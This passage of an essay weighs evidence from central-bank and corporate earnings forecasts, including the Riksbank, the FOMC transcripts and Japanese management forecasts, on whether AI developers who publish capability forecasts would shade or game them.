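The same confusion could easily arise with capability forecasts. A safety team may report the earliest date it thinks worth preparing for, and a reader may take this as the date the team expects. If the capability arrives a year later, the team will look alarmist even though it did its job. Developers using METR's template avoid this problem by giving several percentiles, so they can prepare for the 10th-percentile date without presenting it as the median.

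Later work has also softened the 2008 result. Christina Romer described it to the Minneapolis Fed as a first pass with limited data. Franses et al., in *How Good Are FOMC Forecasts?*, re-examined whether the criticism could be interpreted differently. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, particularly when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. Binder and Wetzel connect the improvement to those conditions, so it can't simply be credited to publication, although the Fed published much more in those years than before. Senior people may add most when the usual models stop working, and that could be true of AI executives too.

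### The Swedish rate path

Since 2007 the Riksbank has published a forecast of its own policy rate, which was called the repo rate for most of that period. When it evaluated its forecasts for 2011 to 2020, the Riksbank found that its repo rate forecasts were the least accurate of any forecaster it compared, even though it sets that rate itself. Its unemployment forecasts were relatively accurate, and its growth and inflation forecasts were about average.

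The Riksbank repeatedly forecast higher rates than it later set. In 2011, when the rate was about 2%, it forecast a rise to above 3% within three years. Instead, it began cutting that December and reached zero in October 2014. It then took the rate below zero, and in December 2016 it expected to start raising it at the beginning of 2018. By April 2017 the expected date was the middle of 2018, and by April 2018 it was towards the end of that year. The increase came in December 2018. The date had slipped by almost a year in total, but each delay was small enough to look like a minor adjustment.

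Nordström (2020), in *A forecast evaluation of the Riksbank's policy‐rate projections*, compared the Riksbank's forecasts of its own policy rate with forecasts inferred from market prices between 2007 and 2019. The Riksbank's were less accurate, mainly because of what happened from 2010 to 2014. Traders could read the Riksbank's forecasts and still bet against them. Developers also control much of what they would have to predict, and they too could know their own intentions but misjudge the events that will change them.

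Some of the error was bad luck. Interest rates fell around the world for longer than most people expected, and members of the Fed's committee made much the same mistake. Their median estimate of the normal long-run US rate dropped from 4.25% in 2012 to 2.5% in 2019, mostly in small steps. In a Riksbank study of 2007 to 2009, reported by The Local, all five forecasters predicted higher rates than occurred, and the Riksbank did worst. Bad luck can explain why they all erred in the same direction, but it doesn't easily explain why the Riksbank erred most. However, in a later evaluation covering 2012 to 2021, the Riksbank noted that differences between forecasters were generally small.

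Strategy could account for part of the remainder. In the years after 2010, the Riksbank worried about household debt and kept interest rates higher than low inflation seemed to warrant. Publishing a forecast of higher rates might have discouraged people from taking on large mortgages, even if rates never rose. Nordström discusses a possible link between this policy and the forecast errors, and the timing fits. But the policy could also have produced honest errors if the Riksbank expected to keep rates high and then could not.

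Central banks also seem to have blurred the boundary between forecasts and targets. The Riksbank (2017) found that its inflation forecasts were relatively good in the short term and poorer more than a year ahead. A central bank that is supposed to bring inflation to 2% can hardly publish a forecast in which it fails to do so. If its long-range inflation forecast always returns to target, then whenever inflation is too low, the forecast must also show the economy recovering and interest rates rising. An AI developer that had promised to have safeguards ready before its models reached a capability tier might find it similarly awkward to forecast that the models would reach that tier before the safeguards were ready.

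Anchoring is the other common explanation. But anchoring, strategy and a run of bad luck would all produce repeated delays like Sweden's, so the published paths alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

The board did at least publish its disagreements. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor until 2013, repeatedly dissented in favour of a lower interest rate path, so the public could see that someone with the same information expected something different. If an AI company published only one agreed forecast of 40%, readers would not know whether everyone there believed 40%, or half believed 70% and half 10%.

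Sweden's parliament also pays outsiders to examine the Riksbank's record. The Riksdag (2025) lists external reviews covering 1995–2005, 2005–2010 and 2010–2015, followed by shorter annual reports. Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, wrote the 2010–2015 review, which covers the years with the largest errors in rate forecasts. Alexius (2016), in *Förståndig men blodfattig utvärdering av penningpolitiken 2010–15*, called their review sensible but bloodless and noted that most of it went through the minutes of the board's meetings. These minutes let reviewers examine how the forecasts were made as well as how accurate they were. The Riksdag (2026) has since released an evaluation with a chapter on forecast performance and the causes of errors in the inflation forecasts. The European Code has no comparable arrangement for developers.

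The Riksbank now separates its intentions from its expectations. According to Lundh (2025), in *Riksbank Preview*, the board takes ownership of only the first three quarters of the interest-rate path, which count as a signal of policy, while the rest is a staff forecast. An AI developer could similarly separate the training runs it has approved from its guesses about later ones. Readers would then know which part of a missed forecast was due to a change of plan.

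### Slow revision with and without an audience

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts for 2022 also moved in one direction for months. In November 2021 the Bank expected a peak of about 5%. By February it expected just over 7%, by May just over 10% and by August just over 13%. The Fed's projections for its own interest rate moved similarly. In December 2021 the median committee member expected a rate of 0.9% at the end of 2022. This rose to 1.9% in March, 3.4% in June and 4.4% in September, which was almost exactly the actual year-end rate.

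Sequences like these could reflect anchoring, but three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go up or down. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also gave forecasters a real reason to revise. A proper test for anchoring has to pool many forecasts.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, ran such a test on American professional forecasters, mostly economists at banks, companies and research firms. They took the average forecast in each quarter, measured how much it had changed since the previous quarter, and checked whether the change predicted the remaining error:

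*outcome* − *new forecast* = *a* + *β* × (*new forecast* − *old forecast*) + *error*.

If forecasters made full use of the news, *β* would be zero. For inflation over the coming year, it was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by half a percentage point, inflation typically turned out 0.6 points higher than the revised forecast, so forecasters had raised their forecasts by less than half as much as they should have.

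This is strong evidence that forecasts adjust slowly, but not that publishing them is the cause. The survey publishes individual answers under code numbers instead of names, so its participants have little public reputation to protect. If an average of anonymous forecasts moves this slowly, a central bank may also revise its forecasts slowly for reasons unrelated to its public audience.

An average forecast can adjust slowly even when each forecaster responds fully to new information. If ten economists learn of a price shock at different times over a year and each responds fully on hearing of it, their average will still rise gradually for months. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters often revised too much, even where the average revised too little. The anonymised industry forecast that signatories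 of the European Code have discussed would combine estimates from several developers. This would cancel some of their individual mistakes, but the combined figure could likewise lag behind what the best-informed company already knew.

Forecasters may also revise slowly on purpose, because a large change looks like an admission of error. Suppose a developer's staff raise their estimate of reaching a cyber tier from 20% to 60% after one striking test result. If the company publishes 30%, then 45%, then 60%, each revision will look measured, but the first two published figures will be below the staff's actual estimate. Anchoring on the earlier forecast would produce the same pattern, and readers could distinguish the two explanations only by seeing the staff's private forecasts.

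### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The best evidence on how publicity affects policymakers comes from transcripts of the Federal Reserve's FOMC meetings. The committee had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In the autumn of 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Fed agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the conversation was private with what they said once they knew others would read it.

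Members of the Federal Open Market Committee disagreed less often in public than in the meeting room. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that under Alan Greenspan, the chair from 1987 to 2006, members dissented in fewer than one in ten formal votes, which were public, but voiced disagreement roughly three times in ten in the discussions beforehand. This is direct evidence of shading, because the same people gave different answers to the same question depending on the audience.

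In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared meetings before and after the discussions also stopped being private, recording whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members became less willing to voice disagreement. A committee that hears fewer objections loses some of the benefit of having several members, even before anyone writes a forecast.

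Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found a benefit to weigh against this. They used a computer to sort the words of all 149 meetings Greenspan chaired into 40 topics, such as inflation, growth or the banking system. They could then measure how many topics each member raised, how often members cited figures, and how closely they followed Greenspan's choice of topics.

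Everyone's way of speaking changed after 1993, but many things other than publicity could have caused that. The researchers therefore compared newer members with longer-serving ones. Newer members had more to gain or lose from their reputations, so publicity should have affected them more. A booming economy should have affected how both groups spoke.

Publicity led newer members to prepare more, but it also made them more conformist. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and used more numbers than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. When it then discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics.

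Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring influence, which they judged by whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, and the researchers concluded that better preparation outweighed the extra conformity. This gives some support to publication, but influence is an indirect measure of quality. Members might take up a topic because it was safe to discuss on the record rather than because it was informative. The researchers also did not measure whether the committee's forecasts or decisions became more accurate. And if publicity made new and old members equally cautious, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

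The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of the transcripts from that of the Fed's public statements. Fortune (2026) notes that the Fed issued its first post-meeting statement on 4 February 1994, only months after members learned about the transcripts. That statement announced the first rate rise in five years, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day. Members now had an immediate public audience as well as the transcripts' future readers. Comparing new members with old ones removes some of this problem, but only if the statements affected both groups alike. Meade and Stasavage's simpler comparison is more vulnerable to it.

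These results suggest that engineers at an AI developer may bring better evidence to a meeting if they know outsiders will read their analysis, but may also be slower to contradict a chief executive who has already given a date for a new capability. The company would get more of the benefit if staff wrote down their own estimates before the most senior person gave one.

Forecasters can distort their forecasts even without a public audience. All FOMC members submit forecasts, but only some vote at any one time. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC*, studied individual members' forecasts from the 1990s, which the Fed kept confidential for about ten years. Non-voting members who favoured higher interest rates tended to forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured lower rates tended to forecast less. They seem to have used their forecasts to influence colleagues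 because they could not vote. A safety team at an AI developer that lacks the power to stop a release could exaggerate a danger for the same reason, and keeping its forecast private would not prevent that.

### The Federal Reserve reconsiders its projections

The Fed is now divided over whether its published forecasts do harm. Four times a year since 2012, it has published the dot plot, a chart that shows each policymaker's expected path for interest rates as anonymous dots. Kevin Warsh, a former member of the rate-setting committee who became chair in 2026, made the sceptics' case against publication at his confirmation hearing. He told senators that officials "hold on to those forecasts longer than they should" once the whole world has seen them (Pringle, 2026, *Wall Street won’t like it—but Kevin Warsh may mark the end*).

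In June 2026, Federal Reserve Chairman Warsh declined to submit a "dot", his projection for interest rates, so the chart showed projections from 18 policymakers instead of 19. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), he says that submitting one would not be helpful in conducting policy, and announces a task force that he expects to propose changes to the projections. But he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting their dots, and said he thought they did not feel bound by them.

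That month's numbers give some support to the more relaxed view. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that policymakers' median forecast for inflation at the end of 2026 jumped from 2.7% in March to 3.6% in June, after a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. Policymakers were evidently able to abandon a number they had published three months earlier. But this may be easier after large, visible news. The Riksbank's trouble came from a slow change, during which there was never an obvious moment to start again.

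Mahedy, who watched the Fed's process at first hand for years, agrees with Warsh in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (2026) that committee members had become "cornered by their publicly released forecasts" and suffered from some groupthink. Mahedy adds that most of the committee regards transparency as the bedrock of monetary policy, and that less than a year before Warsh arrived, it finished a long review of its practices and left them unchanged. Saphir reports that many policymakers believe openness makes their policy work better because investors and the public understand what the Fed is trying to do. Openness could benefit that audience even if Warsh is right about its effect on the forecasters.

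The Federal Reserve (2026) published projections as usual in September. In late October Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would cover only long-term strategy, with no vote on rates. His opening statement did not mention the projections. Mahedy thought the task forces' year-end deadline was beginning to look ambitious.

Saphir mentions a more modest complaint, which policymakers accept, that the dot plot does not show how each person's view of inflation and employment leads to their view of interest rates. A reader can see that someone expects two rate rises but not what would change their mind. Warsh added that each of his colleagues' forecasts was only the most likely of several scenarios, and not necessarily more likely than all the others combined. Investors still treated nine forecasts of higher rates as a promise. A developer that published 2028 as the most likely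 year for a dangerous capability could mislead readers in the same way if it thought the capability had a 30% chance of arriving that year and a 45% chance of arriving earlier.

Warsh's other objection is that if traders spend their time working out what the Fed will do, market prices only reflect the Fed's own opinion. He regards those prices as perhaps the most important source of information for policymakers, because traders notice things the Fed has missed. Traders don't always adopt a central bank's view, and in Sweden they bet against the Riksbank. But AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, so independent forecasters would have good reason to copy a developer's published date. The developer might then mistake their agreement for confirmation. It could guard against this by collecting outside forecasts before releasing its own.

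## What companies' published earnings forecasts show

Managers who forecast their company's profits are in much the same position as AI developers would be. They know more about the business than outsiders do, they can influence the result, and the company's share price may move when they publish. In some countries, rules require them to publish. The main difference is that a profit forecast is easy to check, because the actual profit is known within about a year and an auditor examines it.

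### Japan's near-compulsory forecasts

Japanese stock exchanges have long expected listed companies to forecast the coming year's sales and profits when they announce the past year's results. *Management Forecasts in Japan* (Kato, Skinner and Kunimura, 2009) calls these forecasts "effectively mandated", although managers have considerable latitude over the numbers. *Managerial discretion over initial earnings forecasts* (Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto, 2022) counted each company once a year from 1997 to 2007 and found that companies published a forecast in 38,068 of its 40,647 cases. Because so few companies abstained, the results cannot simply reflect which managers felt confident enough to forecast.

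The first forecasts of the year were too high on average. Managers then lowered them as the year went on, so most companies finished at or above their latest forecast. For example, a company might forecast a profit of 11 billion yen in May, cut that to 10 billion in the winter and report 10.1 billion. Judged only on its final forecast, the company would seem slightly cautious, even though its first forecast was too optimistic. A developer's last forecast before a model is ready could likewise be accurate but not very useful, because work on safeguards has to start months earlier, based on what the developer expected then.

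Small companies, poor performers and companies with a lot of insider ownership were the most optimistic. Companies that had been too optimistic in the past also tended to remain so, even though Japanese managers received a clear result every year, which is more feedback than most developers will get. Kato and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation is not enough to make managers forecast accurately. These findings count against the supporters' hope that a public record will teach forecasters to do better. Some of the over-optimistic managers may have known that their forecasts were too high and seen an advantage in it.

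Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto compared 38,813 forecasts from 1997 to 2019 with the profit each company had just reported. The distribution of the differences had a break at zero, which suggests that managers who expected a small fall in profit often forecast no change or a small rise instead. Investors rewarded companies, at least in the short run, for avoiding a forecast fall, even when a statistical model based on the companies' accounts indicated that managers had inflated the forecast. Those companies later performed worse.

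A few companies can account for most of the bias. Hah, Kim and Cho (2011), in *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses*, attribute 61.6% of the overall optimism to 5.25% of companies, which were trying to avoid forecasting a loss, partly because of how their main bank would see it. The typical forecast was therefore much better than the average error implies, and the worst distortion came where an honest forecast would have caused trouble. An AI developer might similarly distort any date or probability that would oblige it to buy expensive safeguards. A regulator that looked only at the average error across all of a developer's forecasts could easily miss this distortion.

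Japan also has a rule about revisions, and this one is legally binding. A company must publish a new forecast if it expects sales to differ from the old one by at least 10%, or profits by at least 30%. In *Do managers really disclose bad news early?*, Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues (2024) used 18,053 observations from 2009 to 2022 to measure how share prices moved when companies revised their profit forecasts. Earlier researchers had found that US share prices react more strongly to bad news than to good, and inferred that managers hold back bad news and then release it all at once. In Japan, cuts to forecasts moved prices less than increases did, and Iwasaki and colleagues think the rule helps to bring bad news out sooner.

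However, investors who know that Japanese forecasts start too high will expect cuts, so those cuts should not move the price much. The Japanese result might therefore reflect the investors' experience more than the managers' promptness. Even so, a similar trigger could help keep capability forecasts current between annual reviews.

In 2010 the business federation Keidanren argued that quarterly reports had made companies' earnings forecasts less useful, and asked the authorities to consider abolishing the forecasts or making them fully voluntary. About 97% of listed companies used the standard format in that year's reporting round. Yoshii (2012), in *TSE Relaxed Earnings Forecast Disclosure Rules*, describes the compromise that the Tokyo Stock Exchange adopted in March 2012. Companies no longer had to consult the exchange or explain themselves before leaving the forecast out or changing its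 form. They could choose what to forecast and over what period, and could give a range instead of a single number. Almost two-thirds of the brokers' analysts Yoshii's team consulted criticised the idea of letting companies forecast different items or periods.

The exchange also encouraged companies to say whether a number was an objective forecast, a target or a conservative commitment. Developers could use the same labels, since readers who mistake a conservative commitment for a forecast will expect too little.

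Few companies took the chance to stop publishing forecasts. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Statistics on Status of Financial Results Announcements* (2026) reports that 2,010 of the 2,147 companies whose financial year ended in March 2026 (93.6%) published an earnings forecast. Of the 137 that did not, 64 said they would publish one when they could calculate it, and 42 said that forecasting was too difficult. The war in the Middle East had disrupted oil supplies that spring, and the oil producer INPEX replaced its forecast with a range and explained the oil prices and exchange rates behind each scenario. When nearly all companies publish forecasts, a company that stops may worry about what investors will infer. AI developers might likewise keep publishing capability forecasts after a requirement to do so had ended.

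### The same companies in public and in private

Researchers studying published forecasts usually cannot distinguish sincere optimism from deliberate shading, because they do not know what the managers believed. Japan has rare evidence of those beliefs. Since 2004 its government has run a confidential quarterly survey in which companies forecast their sales and profits for the same year as in their public forecasts. The law forbids officials from using the answers to penalise a company, and nearly 90% of large companies respond. Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan (2020), in *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?*, matched the two sets of forecasts for more than 1,800 listed companies a year, beginning with 2005.

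Both the public and private forecasts were too optimistic on average, and the private ones were more so. Much of the optimism that Kato and colleagues found was therefore probably sincere, and years of publishing forecasts had not removed it. Managers lowered their numbers slightly in public. For profits, the public and private forecasts differed by at most about a tenth of the range containing the middle half of the companies' forecast errors.

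The public forecasts were also more accurate than the private ones. Managers might have prepared the public ones with more care, which would support the case for publication. But a company that is too optimistic in private will also become more accurate if it lowers the public number merely to protect itself, because the two biases partly cancel out. A company can also make a public forecast come true by adjusting its results.

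Charoenwong and colleagues found signs of such adjustment. An unusually large number of companies earned slightly more than their public profit forecast, but the same profits did not cluster just above the private forecasts. Companies whose public forecast was lower than their private one also tended to invest less than they had planned and to use more of the discretion that accounting rules allow. They may have been trying to make sure they met the public forecast. Or some may have heard bad news between the two forecasts and responded sensibly by lowering the second and cutting their spending. The researchers tested several versions of this timing problem and still found the gap.

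The gap also varied in ways that suggest managers were shading their public forecasts. It was wider where bonuses made up more of executives' pay, and executives' pay rose the year after they published a lower number than they filed, while ordinary employees' pay hardly changed. The gap was roughly 60% smaller at companies whose chief executive had held the job for at least seven years, and was presumably harder to dismiss. Companies that privately named financing as their most pressing problem instead published higher numbers than they filed.

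To test whether investors' attention caused the shading, the researchers looked for times when events in other countries and industries distracted a Japanese company's foreign shareholders. During those periods, the company's public forecast moved closer to its private one. Because the events had nothing to do with the company's prospects, this is some of the best evidence available that an audience changes what forecasters report.

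The companies revised their private forecasts more often too. Within a year, 76% of the private forecasts were distinct numbers, compared with 54% of the public ones. This fits the sceptics' view that publishing a forecast makes people reluctant to change it, but the reporting rules could explain some or all of the difference. The government asked for a forecast every quarter, while a company had to update its public forecast only after a large change.

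A regulator that received both a private filing and a public forecast could make the same comparison for AI developers, though with far fewer cases. The private filings might be less frank than the Japanese survey answers, because the European AI Office enforces the rules that developers report under, while the officials who ran the survey could not act against a company over its answers. The survey answers may also have been prepared less carefully than public forecasts, because nobody would score them.

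### Other mandates, and forecasts that nobody requires

Since 2000, China has required listed companies to publish an earnings forecast when they expect a loss or an extreme change in profits. Other listed companies may forecast voluntarily. Huang, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *The effects of a mixed approach toward management earnings forecasts* that the compulsory forecasts gave investors useful information. They also found that companies forced to forecast were more likely to do so voluntarily later, apparently because managers had become familiar with the procedure.

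This is encouraging for supporters, since a requirement might push developers to build forecasting skills that they then keep using. Yang, in *Management earnings forecast decisions in a regulated regime*, found that Chinese forecasts also became more precise, more accurate and less biased over time. Chinese companies and their investors changed in many other ways over the same years, so the rule may explain only part of the improvement. Chinese companies also had an easier task than Japanese ones. They had to forecast only once they expected a loss, when they already knew a good deal about how the year was going, while Japanese companies have to forecast with the whole year ahead of them.

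Some countries have required companies to include a profit forecast in the prospectus when they first sell shares to the public. *The Accuracy of Profits Forecasts in Initial Public Offering Prospectuses* (Firth and Smith, 1992) found that forecasts by New Zealand companies were on average much too optimistic. *The Accuracy of Earnings Forecasts in IPO Prospectuses on the Kuala Lumpur Stock Exchange* (Jelic, Saadouni and Briston, 1998) found that Malaysian companies usually earned more than they had forecast. The economy strongly influenced the direction of the errors, since the New Zealand companies sold their shares in the years around the 1987 stock market crash. But if similar requirements can produce large errors in either direction, a legislator can't predict the bias from the requirement alone. A company also makes a prospectus forecast only once, so it can't use the result to improve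 its next one. A developer making its first forecast for a new tier would be in much the same position.

In the United States, companies choose whether to forecast, and fewer than half of listed companies publish numerical forecasts of sales or profits. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) studied when companies with a clear motive to bias their forecasts do so. These included companies in financial distress, which want to look healthy, and companies with few competitors, which want to hide high profits from potential rivals. When bias was hard for investors to detect, distressed companies issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, and companies with few competitors issued more pessimistic forecasts than those with many.

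In their published 2005 paper, Rogers and Stocken report that investors adjusted for the bias they could predict, though how well they did so depended on the kind of news in the forecast. Readers can therefore partly protect themselves if they understand a company's motives and have seen enough of its forecasts.

AI developers have few competitors and their forecasts would be very hard to check, so they resemble the companies whose earnings forecasts were most often biased. Defining each capability tier by a test that outsiders can run would limit the room for bias, which publication alone cannot do.

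### Whether forecasting improves decisions inside the company

Executives are badly calibrated when they forecast in private, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, used a quarterly survey in which finance chiefs at American companies predicted the return on the stock market. The executives gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they had been well calibrated, the return would have fallen between the two figures about 80% of the time. It did so in 36% of more than 13,000 forecasts collected over a decade.

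If the executives' errors followed a bell curve centred on the middle of each range, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the outcome as often as the executives expected. A developer whose ranges were too narrow by the same factor, and who expected a capability in 9 to 15 months, should have said roughly 4 to 20 months. Executives who were overconfident about the stock market were also overconfident about their own companies' prospects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more.

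Nobody published these forecasts under the executives' names, and the survey did not score them. Publication would not necessarily have widened the ranges, because published ranges have their own faults. American companies often forecast their profits as a range, and Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto cite a study by Ciconte and colleagues (2014) in which actual profits tended to land near the top of the range rather than the middle. Managers had apparently set the lower end to make the forecast easy to beat. A reader who took the midpoint as the company's best guess would have been too pessimistic.

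Better forecasters seem to make better decisions. In *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions* (2014), Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues compared the quality of American companies' published earnings forecasts with the quality of their investments. They found that companies with better forecasts made better acquisitions and spent more wisely on buildings and equipment. The researchers concluded that outsiders can use published forecasts to judge decisions they cannot see.

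The study's premise is that managers use similar skills to predict next year's earnings and to predict what a new factory will bring in, so a capable manager will do well at both whether or not the earnings forecast is published. The study does not show that publishing a forecast improved anyone's decisions. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2021) found that British companies with better management practices predicted both their own results and the economy more accurately. It used a survey of about 8,000 companies, whose answers the national statistics office kept confidential. Publication therefore cannot explain the British link, and good management is a plausible explanation for the link in the American study too.

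Accuracy itself still matters. *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy* followed more than 1,000 large Japanese companies over 25 years and found that those expecting faster economic growth went on to hire and invest more. Executives evidently act on their forecasts, or at least on the beliefs behind them. Errors in either direction were associated with lower profits. Similarly, an AI developer could waste money by expecting a dangerous capability too early, or be caught unprepared by expecting it too late.

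A company's internal systems limit how good its forecasts can be. *Reporting of Internal Control Deficiencies, Restatements, and Management Forecasts* found that Japanese companies that reported weaknesses in their financial controls, or had to correct their past figures, made less accurate forecasts. The exchange expected these companies to forecast, but that had not made them fix their systems first. Similarly, a developer with poor records of its test results would probably file a poor forecast, although a regulator might learn from the errors where to look for problems.

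To test whether requiring forecasts improves decisions, researchers need a rule that applies to some companies but not to similar ones. Japan's 2012 reform is little help because so few companies stopped forecasting. An American accounting rule introduced in 2001 comes closer. When a company buys a business for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill. The rule made companies with goodwill estimate each year what the businesses they had bought were now worth, which usually meant forecasting the cash those businesses would bring in. Cheng, Cho and Yang (2018), in *Financial Reporting Changes and the Internal Information Environment*, found that these companies' earnings forecasts then became more accurate relative to those of companies the rule did not affect.

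This is probably the best evidence from companies that being made to forecast can improve what managers know. The benefit extended beyond the valuations the rule required to earnings forecasts, which it didn't cover. But the rule made managers do the analysis and defend it to well-informed auditors who could insist on changes, without making them publish their cash-flow forecasts. A private filing to a competent regulator would resemble that arrangement more than a public forecast would. Managers could also draw on years of accounts for each business, whereas a developer has little history for predicting a capability that no model has yet shown.

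Managers can sometimes learn from a public reaction as well. In *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, Luo (2005) found that companies were more likely to abandon a planned merger if their share price had fallen when they announced it. The fall suggested that thousands of investors with money at stake thought the merger was a bad idea. Publishing a capability forecast might prompt useful criticism too, but few outsiders know much about an unreleased model. The developer's share price could also fall because investors disliked the cost of safeguards, not because they disbelieved the forecast.

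Other rule changes point to possible harm, though they concern reports of past results rather than forecasts. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found that American companies cut investment substantially after moving to more frequent reports between 1950 and 1970. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found no clear effect on investment when Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007. The British reports could be mostly text, so they may have given managers fewer numbers to worry about.

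### When the forecast becomes a target

Executives will give up a good deal to meet an earnings target. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 finance executives in the United States. To meet a target, 80% said they would cut spending on such things as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small cost to the company's value. The questions were hypothetical, but people do not usually exaggerate how far they would go to make their results look good.

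The benchmarks American executives most often considered important were profit for the same quarter a year earlier (85%) and the analysts' consensus forecast (73.5%). Many cared little about their own company's published forecast. Iwasaki, Kitagawa and Shuto contrast this with a Japanese survey based on the same questionnaire, in which 97% regarded management's forecast as the most important benchmark. The two countries differ in many ways, but requiring every company to publish a forecast could plausibly also lead investors, and therefore managers, to treat it as the benchmark to beat.

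Boards reinforce this through executive pay. Otomasa, Shiiba and Shuto (2015), in *Management Earnings Forecasts as a Performance Target in Executive Compensation Contracts*, found evidence that Japanese companies use the opening forecast as a target when they decide executives' pay. This gives executives a reason to forecast lower earnings than they expect, and a further reason to make sure the result does not fall short. The forecast is then a less reliable guide to what the company believes, and comparing it with the result is a poorer test of how good the forecast was.

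Junior managers can also distort a company's forecast, even when its executives don't intend to mislead investors. An American Accounting Association summary of research on budgeting describes how junior managers build slack into their internal budgets so that they can beat them. This slack then carries over into the published forecast, especially when the managers' pay depends closely on performance. A research team at an AI developer might similarly promise its managers less than it expects to deliver. Forecasters who relied on the team's schedule would then give too late a date for a capability, even if lawyers hadn't changed the forecast.

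Scoring forecasts makes forecasters more tempted to manipulate the outcome. In the theoretical model in *Capital Market Prices, Management Forecasts, and Earnings Management* (Beyer, 2009), investors do not know how erratic a company's business is, so they treat a large forecast error as a sign of risk, and the share price depends partly on the squared error. A manager who has published a forecast therefore manipulates earnings to bring them closer to it.

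The Brier score is also a squared error, and a developer has more control over the outcome than most finance chiefs do. Suppose a developer publishes a 30% chance that its model will reach a cyber tier by the end of December, and its tests in November suggest that the model has reached it. If the developer announces this at once, its forecast scores 0.49. If it orders another round of tests and announces the result in January, the forecast scores 0.09. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when the forecaster cannot choose the outcome. A developer with complete control over the announcement could forecast 0%, never declare the tier reached, and get a perfect score of 0.

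A developer would usually have subtler ways to match its forecast. Whether a model has reached a tier often depends on judgments that reasonable people could make either way, such as how hard testers should try to draw out its abilities, or whether help from a human operator disqualifies a result. The developer could also change the tier's definition between forecasts. OpenAI has in the past declared a threshold crossed as a precaution, and a company that had forecast a late date would be less willing to do that.

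A developer could also meet its forecast by changing the model's actual progress, much as a finance chief can cut spending instead of adjusting the accounts. A developer that had forecast a late date might postpone a training run, which would give everyone more time to prepare. If it had forecast an early date and investors were counting on it, it might rush the run and skimp on testing. Delaying only the declaration that a model has a dangerous capability has none of the benefits of delaying the model, because the capability already exists and the safeguards that should accompany it may not start until the company declares it.

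Researchers found that Japanese companies were managing their results because thousands of profit figures clustered just above the companies' forecasts. A handful of developers with four forecasts each would provide too few data points to show such a pattern. To tell whether a developer had delayed declaring that a model had reached a tier, an auditor would need dated test results, a record of any changes to the tier's definition, and the messages in which staff first discussed whether the model had reached it.

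## Which way a developer would bend a published forecast

A company that publishes a profit forecast usually knows that forecasting too high would hurt it more than forecasting too low, because investors react worse to a shortfall than to profits above the forecast. An AI developer's forecast would have readers who want different things, so it is not obvious whether the developer would shade it up or down.

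### The cost of each kind of mistake

In a simple model, a developer publishes a single date for when a capability will arrive. It faces a penalty of *a* for each month the capability arrives early, perhaps because its safeguards are not ready and officials want to know why, and *b* for each month the capability arrives late, perhaps because investors feel misled. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability the developer privately gives to the capability arriving by date *r*.

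If the developer makes its published date one month later, it pays another *a* if the capability has already arrived by then, and saves *b* if it has not. It should keep moving the date until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

*a* × *F*(*r*) = *b* × (1 − *F*(*r*)), which gives *F*(*r*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If forecasting too early and too late by the same amount would hurt the developer equally, it publishes its median, the date by which it thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose its beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 18 months, with a standard deviation of 8 months. If forecasting too late would hurt it three times as much as forecasting too early by the same amount, it should publish the date by which it sees a 25% chance of arrival, about 12.6 months. If forecasting too early would hurt it three times as much, it should publish the 75% date, about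 23.4 months. Two developers with identical beliefs could thus publish dates almost eleven months apart.

The more uncertain the developer is, the more it would distort its forecast. With a standard deviation of 4 months instead of 8, the same costs would move the date by 2.7 months instead of 5.4. Outsiders are unlikely to know enough to notice the distortion where the developer is most uncertain.

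The model leaves out rewards that the developer receives on the day of publication, whatever happens afterwards. If each extra month on the published date earns the developer *g*, say by postponing a demand for safeguards, the condition becomes *F*(*r*) = (*b* + *g*)/(*a* + *b*). With *a* and *b* equal, a *g* half as large as either moves the date from 18 months to 23.4. If *g* is as large as *a*, no date is late enough, because the developer always gains more by publishing a later date than it expects to lose from the error. Where readers reward early dates, *g* is negative and the published date moves earlier. The developer receives these rewards at once, while the penalty for a mistake comes later, when a different chief executive may be in charge.

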